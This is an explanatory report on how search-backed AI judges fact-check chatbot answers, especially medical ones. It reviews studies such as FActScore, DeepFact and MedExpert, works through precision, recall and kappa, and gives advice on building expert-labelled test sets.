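# Fact checking by AI judges with search in medicine, law and science

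## How a search-backed judge checks an answer

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer, or a single statement in it, is correct. Developers use AI judges because human checking is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check short biographies written by language models. Each biography typically had 110 to 155 words and contained 26 to 41 separate facts. A model can check thousands of answers for a small fraction of that cost, but this is useful only if its verdicts are accurate enough.

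The simplest AI judge reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict based on what it retained from training. A search-backed judge retrieves and reads documents before deciding. The difference matters a great deal in medicine, law and science, where most readers don't know enough to notice a wrong dose, a misdescribed ruling or an overstated finding in a well-written answer. Confident wording makes this worse. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that an assertive tone can skew people's sense of how many factual errors an answer contains.

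### Grading from memory

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes two ways a judge without search goes wrong. It may never have learned the relevant fact, which is most likely with recent events, rare entities and specialised fields, so it has no reliable way to tell a correct answer from a plausible invented one. Or it may have learned the fact and still give a confident wrong verdict. In both cases, nothing in the output marks the verdict as unreliable.

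AI judges also tend to err towards accepting claims. In the *FActScore* experiments, human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. When ChatGPT graded the same biographies from memory, its estimate was 90.1%. When it was given Wikipedia passages to read, its estimate fell to 65.1%. A model that has invented a detail about an obscure person is poorly placed to recognise the error later, and ChatGPT made many more errors about obscure people. The share of supported facts in its biographies fell from 80% for well-known subjects to 16% for rare ones. Much specialist knowledge is also rare in ordinary text, but biographies can't show how far the same pattern applies to it.

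A judge model's lack of knowledge only partly explains why it accepts wrong answers. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade its own answers to general-knowledge questions, and it often accepted a wrong answer even when it could give the right one if asked directly. They also compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three graduate researchers. On one question set, HotpotQA, kappa (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.38 without search and 0.70 with it. In one case, a model named the wrong singer for a television theme song. The judges without search accepted the answer, but the search-backed judge found the right singer and rejected it.

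The gain from search was uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the same judge agreed with a reference grader (GPT-4 given the correct answers) 86% of the time with or without search. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, search raised agreement from 59% to 78%. These results come from older models and everyday questions, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models or to questions about drug interactions. But the pattern is consistent with search helping most where the judge's own knowledge is sparse or out of date.

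### One claim through the pipeline

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore back, "Ibuprofen may help, and adults may take 400 mg every six hours." *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this dose in an example of how awkward medical checking can be. Here it illustrates how a judge checks an answer and is not a guide to the correct dose.

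A language model first splits the answer into claims, each making one checkable statement. For an answer about taking ibuprofen for back pain, it should produce claims such as "Ibuprofen may help back pain" and "Adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours". The model has to restore the drug's name in the dose claim, because "400 mg every six hours" alone could refer to any drug.

The judge then needs a search query. Huang and colleagues use the claim itself, with an instruction to find biomedical passages that can verify or refute it. In *SAGE*, the judge writes its own queries. It bases the first on the user's question alone, to avoid presuming that the answer is right, and refines the query after reading the results.

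The query goes to a retriever, a program that searches a collection of documents for the passages most similar to the query. Huang and colleagues' main collection holds 30.3 million passages from PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), StatPearls (a clinical reference work) and medical textbooks. The retriever returns ten passages for each claim.

The judge then reads the ten passages alongside the claim. Its instructions tell it to rely only on those passages, to quote the content that drove its decision, and to write out its reasoning before choosing one of four verdict labels:

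- **Supported:** the relevant passages, taken together, back the claim.
- **Refuted:** the passages directly contradict the claim.
- **No evidence:** the passages are off the topic, or too thin to settle the matter.
- **Conflicting evidence:** some passages back the claim and others contradict it. Huang and colleagues call this label "Ambiguous".

Suppose the most useful passage gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 400 mg dose is then within the range for anyone between 40 and 80 kg, but below it for someone of 90 kg, whose range starts at 450 mg. To use the passage, the judge has to assume a body weight and check that the passage applies to adults. It also has to look elsewhere for "every six hours", because a per-kilogram figure doesn't specify how often to take the dose. A judge that does the calculation and makes generous assumptions might choose "supported", while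 a stricter one would choose "no evidence".

A careless judge might choose "refuted" just because the numbers differ. Huang and colleagues count treating evidence as contradicting a claim when it doesn't as "inferential overreach". They found overreach in 6.4% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 22.1% of those from Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. These percentages are estimates because another model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the verdicts.

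Finally, the labels are combined into a result for the whole answer. One way is to score the answer by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. If the judge labels the claim about back pain as supported but finds no evidence for the dose, the answer scores 50%. Every claim counts equally, so a dangerous dose lowers the score no more than a minor error in an aside.

The other way is to flag errors. Huang and colleagues treat a sentence as wrong if the judge flags any claim in it, and they tried three rules for which labels count as a flag: "refuted" alone, "refuted" plus "no evidence", and everything except "supported". A "no evidence" verdict lets the ibuprofen sentence through only under the first rule. On their clinician-checked test set, moving from the narrowest rule to the broadest more than doubled the share of errors caught.

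### Cited, found or true

In the pipeline above, "supported" means only that a source the judge found backs the claim. It doesn't establish that the source cited in the answer backs the claim, or that the claim is true.

To check a citation, a judge has to open the cited document and read it, because the mere presence of a citation is weak evidence that a claim is supported. Min and colleagues looked at biographies from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached, and found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. A true claim can also carry a citation to a paper on an unrelated subject, so a bad citation doesn't show that the claim is false.

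A retrieved source can also support a false claim. Huang and colleagues describe a chatbot answer that gave "orthostatic hypotension" as another name for dizziness on standing up. A clinician marked this as an error because the term is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection, which define the condition as a measured drop in blood pressure and note that some patients have no symptoms. When given Google results, it supported the same claim, partly because a hospital web page puts the diagnosis in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up".

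Deciding whether a claim is true requires a standard outside the judge and its documents. In practice, that standard is an expert label, meaning a clinician, lawyer or scientist's decision on whether the claim is wrong. Min and colleagues state that their score measures whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. They assumed that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but often fail in medicine, where studies and guidelines can conflict.

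### Counting what a judge catches

Measuring a judge against expert labels requires only counting its right and wrong verdicts. The table uses invented numbers for 100 claims, 20 of which an expert considers wrong.

| | Expert: wrong | Expert: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the claim | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Judge passes the claim | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, which here is 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, here 12 of 18, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R), which is 0.63 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a judge can't get a high F1 by flagging everything.

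Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the same judge, which catches 60% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 7.5% of correct ones, checked 1,000 claims of which only 20 were wrong. It would flag 12 wrong claims and about 74 correct ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 14%. Errors can be this rare in real data. The full set of medical answers that Huang and colleagues used has 224 sentences with errors and 9,950 without.

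Kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The judge and the expert in the table agree on 86 of 100 claims. The judge passes 82% of claims and the expert passes 80%, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 69% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.86 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or about 0.55. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with the expert on 80 claims, but its kappa and recall would both be 0.

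When Huang and colleagues compared Claude's labels for reasoning errors with human ones, raw agreement was 80.0% but kappa was 0.57. Kappa can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other, so the *SAGE* experiments also report macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

In this report, "recall" always means the share of wrong claims that the judge catches. The original papers don't all use the word this way. *SAGE* uses it for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so a judge that accepts every answer has perfect recall.

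### From biographies to expert fields

Min and colleagues introduced the now-familiar form of the pipeline in 2023. They split text into single facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They checked biographies against Wikipedia and warned that the method doesn't suit facts that are nuanced or open to debate.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed collection with Google. Their system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), used GPT-3.5-turbo as its language model (*HalluLens*, 2025). It splits an answer into facts, writes search queries for each one and labels each fact "supported", "irrelevant" or "unsupported", according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). These labels do not distinguish a fact that the search results contradict from one on which the search found nothing, which a doctor would want to know.

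Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes outperformed human annotators, which did much to make the approach attractive. The annotators were crowd workers without specialist training. Outperforming them at looking up general facts is an achievement, and a plausible one because people get tired and work under time pressure, but it is weak evidence of how SAFE would compare with a pharmacist checking a dose.

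Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, adapted the pipeline to medicine and split answers into claims so that conditions such as "if the pain gets worse" stay attached to the advice. They also found that scores varied widely with the model checking the claims and the information it used. They took 300 answers that a language model had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit and checked the same claims several ways. Working from memory, GPT-4o accepted 70.47% of the claims, while OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, accepted 95.12%. A third model, which read retrieved medical passages, accepted 62.96%. It could only accept or reject each claim and often rejected true ones because it lacked a relevant passage, so its score doesn't mean that over a third of the claims were false.

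Later work tested whether the method carries over to expert fields by comparing its verdicts with those of specialists. Huang, Dai and colleagues used answers that clinicians had marked for errors. *DeepFact* (2026) also examined the labels themselves. Its automated checker's verdicts differed from the labels in SciFact, a widely used set of expert-written scientific claims, in 29 cases. In 12 of those, the abstract supplied as evidence didn't support the SciFact label.

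## Fixing what counts as an error when experts disagree

A judge's measured recall and precision depend on the accuracy of the expert labels. If an expert passes a wrong claim and the judge flags it, the judge's measured precision falls even though its verdict is correct. With 10% of the labels wrong, even a flawless judge would seem to get 10% of claims wrong. Some of SciFact's labels had no support in the abstracts attached to them, which raises the question of how often specialists judge such claims correctly.

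### Specialists and hidden known answers

For *DeepFact*, researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, education and environmental engineering, all of whom had published in their area as first author. Each student wrote six research questions on familiar topics, and AI research agents answered them with long reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and labelled about 40 sentences from each as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

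About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by taking sentences from the reports and adding an error of a kind that research agents had made in a pilot study, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding without its qualifiers. This takes little expertise, because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. For the true ones, the researchers picked narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each claim. When the experts later saw how the researchers had made the tests, they accepted 99.3% of the intended answers.

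Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the test set's 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them had been altered to make them false. The experts made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

The experts had reason to try hard, since full payment depended on passing the hidden test. But the test set has only 15 reports, at three per expert, so the result appears to rest on five people. The task was also gruelling. In the pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours, and attention faded over long sessions. A pharmacist checking one dose has an easier job. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The 60.8% is a reason to be wary of one-pass labels on long technical reports, but it is not a good estimate of how accurate experts usually are.

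### Auditing a model's evidence

The *DeepFact* researchers' remedy is a procedure called audit-then-score, in which labels stay open to challenge:

1. Experts label every claim, which gives the first version of the test set.
2. A model, called the challenger, checks the same claims.
3. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, the challenger submits its verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
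4. An auditor compares this with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
5. The accepted changes make a new version of the test set, and the challenger then gets its score against the new labels.

The study had four rounds. The same experts worked unaided in the first, then audited a different agent in each of the other three. The last two agents were versions of the researchers' own verification agent. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims was 60.8% unaided and rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

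Auditing also took less of the experts' time than the original labelling. The first round took 65.5% of their time, and the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 182 by the last round. The researchers also used the data to simulate auditing only some of the disagreements. Auditing a random three-quarters would have brought final accuracy to 89.5%, and auditing a quarter would have brought it to 76.2%.

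Scoring a challenger against labels it has helped to change is risky. If it persuades the auditor to accept a wrong answer, it damages the test set and also gets credit for the mistake. To limit this, the researchers plan to publish each version, keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims, and bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Does the argument sway the auditor?

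A well-written argument may bias an expert towards it, particularly when the expert is unsure. The first audit gives some idea of how often this happened. The counts below are converted from the published percentages of the 143 hidden claims.

| Before the audit | Claims | What the expert did |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | Switched to the right answer on 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | Switched to the wrong answer on 4 |
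| Both wrong | 16 | Stayed wrong on all 16 |
| Both right | 64 | Stayed right on all 64 |

Experts accepted 80% of the good corrections and 17% of the bad ones, so they weren't simply deferring to the agent. The 16 mistakes that experts and the agent shared are more worrying, because the procedure raises only disagreements and so gives nobody a reason to recheck them.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the argument because it had no comparison group of experts who took a second look without one. Some of the improvement may have come just from reviewing the same claims again. A month later, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. But they could again see all the agents' arguments, so any lasting influence from those arguments would also have made their answers consistent.

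Blinded checks on other datasets are better evidence. ExpertQA contains questions written by specialists, with sentence-by-sentence labels on models' answers. The researchers took 30 sentences on which their agent disputed the label and gave them to specialists who saw neither the label nor the agent's verdict. The specialists agreed with the agent on 28. They were allowed to use language models, so their answers weren't fully independent of AI, but the agent's argument can't have swayed them. On SciFact, experts compared the dataset's reasoning with the agent's without knowing which was which. They could settle only 10 of 17 disputes, and preferred the agent's reasoning in 4 of those.

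A medical study gives more reason for concern about influence. In the same study, first-pass annotators missed most of the errors, which shows why it is hard to do without auditing.

### Errors that a majority would miss

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then judged the sections that contained claims. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators. The human annotators had disagreed on 402 of them. In another 389, only GPT-5 had found an error, so a majority vote would have passed them. Most of the rest contained planted errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed.

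Medical experts confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 sections. Fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence for their decisions, confirmed 596. A typical first-pass annotator had caught only 21% of the sections in which the medical experts confirmed an error.

The choice of labels completely changed how good GPT-5 looked as a judge:

| Labels used as the standard | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
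|---|---|---|
| Only sections where all first-pass annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's verdicts were the same in every row. The annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections, so almost everything GPT-5 flagged counts as a false alarm in the first row. A developer with only the unanimous labels would probably have rejected the judge.

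The pattern also appeared in MedExpert, another set of expert-checked chatbot answers. Adjudicators upheld 78% of the errors that GPT-5 flagged and that were missing from the original labels. Some were arguably outside MedExpert's intended scope, such as a misclassified cheese in advice on eating during pregnancy. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

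The comments that adjudicators read may also bias their decisions. Medical experts first judged each section unaided, then judged it again after reading comments by annotators and GPT-5 about possible errors. The share of judgments recording an error rose from 65% to 85%. In 8% of judgments, the expert changed from "no error" to "error". In another 12%, the expert had first said they would need to do research, and nearly all of these judgments became "error" after the expert read the comments. Many of the comments may have been right, but they argued only that there was an error, and reading them is a poor substitute for research. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could have undue influence.

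### Disagreement over the same evidence

Experts still disagree even when they read the same source. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked two doctors to check facts from AI-written health conclusions against a Cochrane review, a systematic review of the evidence on one medical question. The doctors labelled each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. The paper uses these labels to calculate "factual precision", which measures how well an answer matches the review and is different from a judge's precision.

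The two doctors agreed on 69% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.519. A third doctor settled the disagreements. The resulting test set has 129 facts, and each expert spent about six minutes per fact. The best AI judge agreed with one doctor 71% of the time and with the other 68%, so a judge that scores about 70% against a single doctor on this task may be doing as well as a second doctor would. The doctors agreed more often, on 83% of facts, when they only had to decide whether an AI-written conclusion covered a given point from the review.

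Agreement was much lower when experts had to weigh several studies for themselves. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with the original post and the same ten abstracts of randomised trials. The experts rated each abstract for relevance, then chose one of six labels for the claim, ranging from "supports" to "refutes" and including "no relevant abstracts". They worked in three rounds and met to discuss disagreements and improve the instructions.

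In the last round, which covered five claims, kappa for the overall label was 0.124. The experts agreed well on whether an abstract studied the right treatment (0.714), but poorly on whether it studied the right outcome (0.200).

Of the 25 judgments in that round, 20 were "no relevant abstracts". All five experts chose this label for three of the five claims, so they agreed on most claims despite the low kappa. Kappa can mislead when one label is this common, and with only five claims, one or two disputes can change it a lot. Joseph and colleagues warn against overgeneralising from these figures.

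The reasons for disagreement are more useful than the figure. One poster thought herbs could help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping periods. Another asked about pineapple juice for sinus problems. One expert might call the idea a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood because people could rely on it for quick relief. The experts' written explanations were often similar even when their labels differed.

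Many claims also had no trial to settle them. For example, no randomised trial had tested one poster's question about whether grapefruit changes how two epilepsy drugs work. A trial may be unethical, impractical or not worth running, so a label of "no relevant abstracts" often reflects the kind of evidence available. Laypeople's Reddit posts are vaguer than most chatbot answers, but chatbots also write "may help" without saying how much or how soon.

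### Labels based on the judge's own search results

Giving annotators documents to read saves time, but if those documents come from the judge being tested, the labels are no longer independent of it. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, when they compared two automatic checkers with human labels in five broad fields, from engineering to the humanities. VeriScore checked claims against Google results, and OpenFActScore checked them against the full text of a survey paper. Two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in that field, labelled claims from a pool of 958.

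VeriScore agreed with the annotators more than OpenFActScore did, with a kappa of 0.27 against 0.05. But the annotators relied mainly on web snippets that VeriScore had retrieved. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore caution that its higher score may reflect shared evidence rather than better checking. They didn't test this by giving other annotators different documents, so the size of the effect is unknown. The annotators' agreement with one another was also only 0.30, which makes any comparison between the checkers uncertain.

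In the earlier example of orthostatic hypotension, Google results led GPT-5.4 to accept a claim that a clinician had marked as wrong. An annotator who read only those results might well have accepted it too. The test would then count GPT-5.4's verdict as correct, even though the results had misled both the model and the annotator.

A judge can also gain an advantage by helping to choose which claims the experts review. In Cecil and Freedman's study, many sections went to the adjudicators because GPT-5 had flagged them, so the final labels cover the errors GPT-5 found more fully than errors another judge might find. When they reran GPT-5 with the same prompt, its precision against the medical experts' decisions fell from 90% to a median of 82%, and its recall from 71% to 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had contributed nothing to the labels, had a median recall of 59%. Some of the apparent false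 alarms may be real errors that no adjudicator reviewed.

### Building a test set

Annotators need a written definition of an error before they start labeling. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass instructions didn't cover missing information or ask annotators to verify references, yet adjudicators later counted some omissions and reference problems as errors. It also helps to record whether a claim is wrong separately from how much harm it could do. The pineapple juice dispute was largely about harm, which wouldn't be clear from a single label. Experts should label individual claims or short sections, because a rating of the whole answer misses too many errors. Among the short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate".

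Two specialists should label each claim independently, and a third should settle disagreements, as in Jung and colleagues' study. All three need to work in the claim's exact field, because annotators from neighbouring specialities in the *DeepFact* pilot were slower and made more mistakes. They also often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. More senior specialists aren't necessarily better, since faculty members in the pilot were often less attuned to fine details than current PhD students.

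The number of claims to label depends on how many are wrong, because recall is calculated only from the wrong ones. If a judge catches 12 of 20 wrong claims, its true recall could plausibly range from about 40% to 80%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Where a quarter of claims are wrong, finding 100 errors means labelling about 400 claims. Two experts who each spend six minutes per claim would need a combined 80 hours, before any adjudication. Harder material takes longer. Labelling *DeepFact*'s 944 claims took over 400 hours across all rounds, or at least 25 minutes per claim.

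When errors are rare, finding enough of them in a random sample takes too much expert time. In the medical answers that Huang, Dai and colleagues used, about 2% of sentences contained an error, so finding 100 would mean reading some 4,500 sentences. It takes less work to send experts most of the claims that any annotator or judge flagged, plus a random sample of those that nobody flagged, and then weight the results to match the full set. Without the random sample, errors that everyone missed would not be counted, and the judge's recall would look better than it is.

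One can measure how reliable experts are by hiding claims with known answers among those they check. *DeepFact*'s method of planting one error in a genuine sentence works well for this. Where expert time is scarce, *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for generating wrong answers from biomedical data that people have already labelled, for example by changing a number that goes into a clinical calculation. Its test compares pairs of answers, and its best-trained small judge picked the better one 90% of the time when the two differed widely in quality but only 69% when they were close. The hidden claims should therefore include wrong answers that are nearly right. About half the claims should be true, so that an expert who rejects everything can't score well, and it helps to report results for true and false claims separately.

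Experts should search for themselves and commit to a label before they see the judge's evidence. Keeping both labels shows how much the evidence changed their judgments. To test whether those changes were made for good reasons, researchers should also show experts some persuasive but wrong arguments about claims with known answers, and ask a few experts to take a second look without any argument. An expert who says that a claim needs research should do that research before reading anyone else's argument.

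Every label needs a written reason and the source that supports it. *DeepFact* could identify SciFact's faulty labels because the dataset includes its evidence. ExpertQA has no such record for each claim, and many of its disputes could not be settled conclusively. Written reasons also show whether two experts disagree about the facts, the wording or the harm. If they still disagree after adjudication, the test set should mark the claim as contested and keep both explanations. This leaves open how a judge should handle such a claim, but labelling it "right" or "wrong" would penalise the judge for taking a position that a qualified expert also holds.

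## Deciding whether to add search in medicine

Adding search makes a judge slower and more expensive, so it is worth doing only if it helps the judge find the errors that clinicians find. The most detailed medical evidence comes from the study by Huang, Dai and colleagues that supplied the ibuprofen example. Their judges with search missed most of the errors that clinicians had marked in chatbot answers. This result is harder to interpret because the study doesn't show how the same judges would have done without search.

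### The MedExpert test

In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) collected 540 chatbot answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Practising clinicians wrote the 108 questions, and five models answered each one. Clinicians highlighted any text they considered false and explained why. The five models include Llama-2 Chat 7B and OpenBioLLM-70B, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). These are old models, so today's chatbots may make fewer errors or different ones.

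Huang and colleagues split the answers into 27,751 claims and ran them through the pipeline described earlier, which searches 30.3 million passages. In their main results, they counted a claim as flagged only if the judge labelled it "refuted". They tested six judges and four retrievers. One retriever, MedCPT, specialises in medical search. Two others merge MedCPT's ranking with rankings from other search methods, including keyword matching. The fourth, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a general-purpose model.

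Running GPT-5.4 on all the claims cost about $150, or 28 cents per answer, not counting the cost of splitting the answers and retrieving passages. The original clinician annotation cost thousands of dollars.

The researchers considered GPT-5.4 with the Qwen3 retriever the strongest pairing. It flagged 38 of the 224 sentences that clinicians had marked as wrong, a recall of 17.0%, and its F1 was 8.4%.

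Some of those marks were doubtful, so five clinicians rechecked 225 marked sentences (one more than the full-set scores use). They upheld only 86 as errors, removed the error mark from 63, and treated most of the others as omissions or general comments. GPT-5.4 caught 22 of the 86 errors, for a recall of 25.6% and an F1 of 35.2% on this rechecked subset. The clinicians could see the six judges' votes and reasoning, which may have biased them towards the judges' verdicts. But that bias would raise recall, so it can't explain the low result.

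Recall is more useful than F1 here because the jump in F1 from 8.4% to 35.2% comes mostly from a different mix of sentences. About 2% of sentences in the full set are wrong, compared with 38% in the subset. Flagging every sentence in the subset would give an F1 of 55%, higher than any of the six judges achieved.

### Why other medical tests look easier

Huang and colleagues ran the same pairing on four older tests. SciFact and SciFact-Open use scientific claims based on biomedical papers. HealthVer takes its claims from search results for health questions, and CovidFact covers COVID-19. In the table, only "refuted" counts as a flag.

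| Test | Share of items that are wrong | Share of the test's own sources in the collection | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert, all answers | 2% | No sources assigned | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| MedExpert, rechecked subset | 38% | No sources assigned | 25.6% | 35.2% |
| CovidFact | 68% | 14% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| HealthVer | 18% | 42% | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| SciFact-Open | 32% | 81% | 78.7% | 72.5% |
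| SciFact | 21% | 90% | 81.4% | 67.3% |

SciFact's F1 follows from its precision of 57.3% and its recall.

The people who built these older tests matched each claim with documents that could settle it. In SciFact, experts wrote the claims from research papers, so an abstract usually addresses the same point in similar words. A judge that finds the right abstract often needs only to compare two sentences. Huang and colleagues made the tests harder by replacing the original small document sets with the collection of 30.3 million passages, but that collection still contains 90% of SciFact's source papers.

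Nobody makes such a match for a chatbot's answer. One MedExpert claim reads "Closely monitoring the condition may be recommended". Hardly any document could refute that, and a search for it returns passages about monitoring in general. Other claims are specific, but no paper supports them because the chatbot made them up.

Across the four older tests, recall is about 80% where the collection holds most of the sources and below 40% where it holds less than half. This is consistent with missing sources causing the drop but doesn't prove it, because there are only four tests and they also differ in other ways.

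Huang and colleagues describe the fall in F1 from the older tests to MedExpert as an order of magnitude, but F1 exaggerates the gap because it depends on how common errors are. On CovidFact, where two-thirds of claims are false, flagging every claim would score 81%. If errors were as common in MedExpert as in SciFact, GPT-5.4's F1 on the full set would be about 24% with the same recall and false-alarm rate, still far below 67%. The judge's recall is three to five times lower on MedExpert than on the two SciFact tests.

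### Counting missing evidence as an error

A judge can catch more errors if "no evidence" and "conflicting evidence" also count as flags. The table shows the effect for GPT-5.4 with the Qwen3 retriever. The numbers of flagged sentences are estimates based on the published recall and F1.

| Labels that count as a flag | Recall, subset | Precision, subset | Recall, all answers | F1, all answers | Sentences flagged, all answers |
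|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% | 17.0% | 8.4% | About 680 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% | 33.9% | 5.9% | About 2,350 |
| Anything except supported | 55.8% | 47.1% | 45.1% | 5.7% | About 3,300 |

On the subset, the broadest rule more than doubles recall and lowers precision by only nine points. But every sentence in the subset is one that a clinician had once marked as wrong, so it contains no ordinary correct sentences that the rule could wrongly flag.

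On the full set, the broadest rule catches 63 more of the marked errors but adds about 2,600 false alarms, or roughly 40 for each extra error. Someone would have to review a third of all the sentences, and the sentences that pass are only slightly less likely to be wrong. About 2.2% of sentences were wrong before checking, compared with about 2.0% of those that passed under the narrowest rule and 1.8% under the broadest.

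Some of these false alarms are probably real errors the original annotators missed, as Cecil and Freedman's recheck of MedExpert suggests. True precision on the full set is therefore probably higher than these figures, though nobody has rechecked enough unmarked sentences to say how much higher.

Even the broadest rule missed 38 of the 86 upheld errors, because GPT-5.4 labelled every claim in those sentences "supported". It flagged the other 48, and the researchers found that its reasoning matched the clinicians' notes in 38 of them. In the remaining 10, it flagged the right sentence for a different reason, which would send a reviewer looking for the wrong problem.

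### Changing the judge or the retriever

All six judges read passages from the same retriever, and only "refuted" counts as a flag.

| Judge | Recall, subset | Precision, subset | F1, subset | Recall, all answers | F1, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 34.9% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 24.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% | 56.4% | 35.2% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22.1% | 63.3% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
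| Mistral Small 4 | 19.8% | 58.6% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 16.3% | 56.0% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.1% | 53.8% | 14.1% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

Mistral Small 3 has the highest recall, although it came out in January 2025 and is the smallest of the five open models. Its successor, Mistral Small 4, is about five times larger and caught fewer errors.

This is weak evidence that older or smaller judges are better. With only 86 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 26% to 45% for Mistral Small 3 and from 18% to 36% for GPT-5.4, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Mistral Small 3 also flags more readily. On the full set, it caught about 17 more marked errors than GPT-5.4 but raised about 470 more false alarms. Huang and colleagues attribute much of its lead to lucky guesses, because its reasoning was faulty more often than that of the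 other five judges.

Medical training may help a little. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, caught 14 of the 86 errors, while Gemma 3 caught 7. Both caught fewer than the general-purpose models.

Changing the retriever made less difference. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, recall ranged from 18.6% (16 errors caught) to 25.6% (22 errors), and none of the differences was significant. The retriever did change the labels. GPT-5.4 found no evidence for 26% of claims with MedCPT, but for only 8% with Qwen3. Most of the claims that gained evidence became "supported", which rose from 65% to 78% of claims, while "refuted" rose only from 5% to 7%. Better retrieval mainly led the judge to accept more claims, which helps confirm true statements but does little to expose false ones. Many of the passages were still a poor fit for the claim.

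### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrong. A judge with 26% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate gives these results:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Passed | 22 | 921 | 943 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Precision is 8 out of 57, or about 14%. The 5% false-alarm rate is slightly low, since GPT-5.4's rate on the full set was about 6.5% by the original labels.

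The flags are still useful. A clinician who reviews the 57 flagged claims will find 8 errors, while 57 claims picked at random would contain about 2. Passes are much less useful, because they only lower the chance that a claim is wrong from 3% to about 2.3%. A developer could reasonably use this judge to decide what a clinician reads first, but shouldn't tell users that the remaining claims have been verified.

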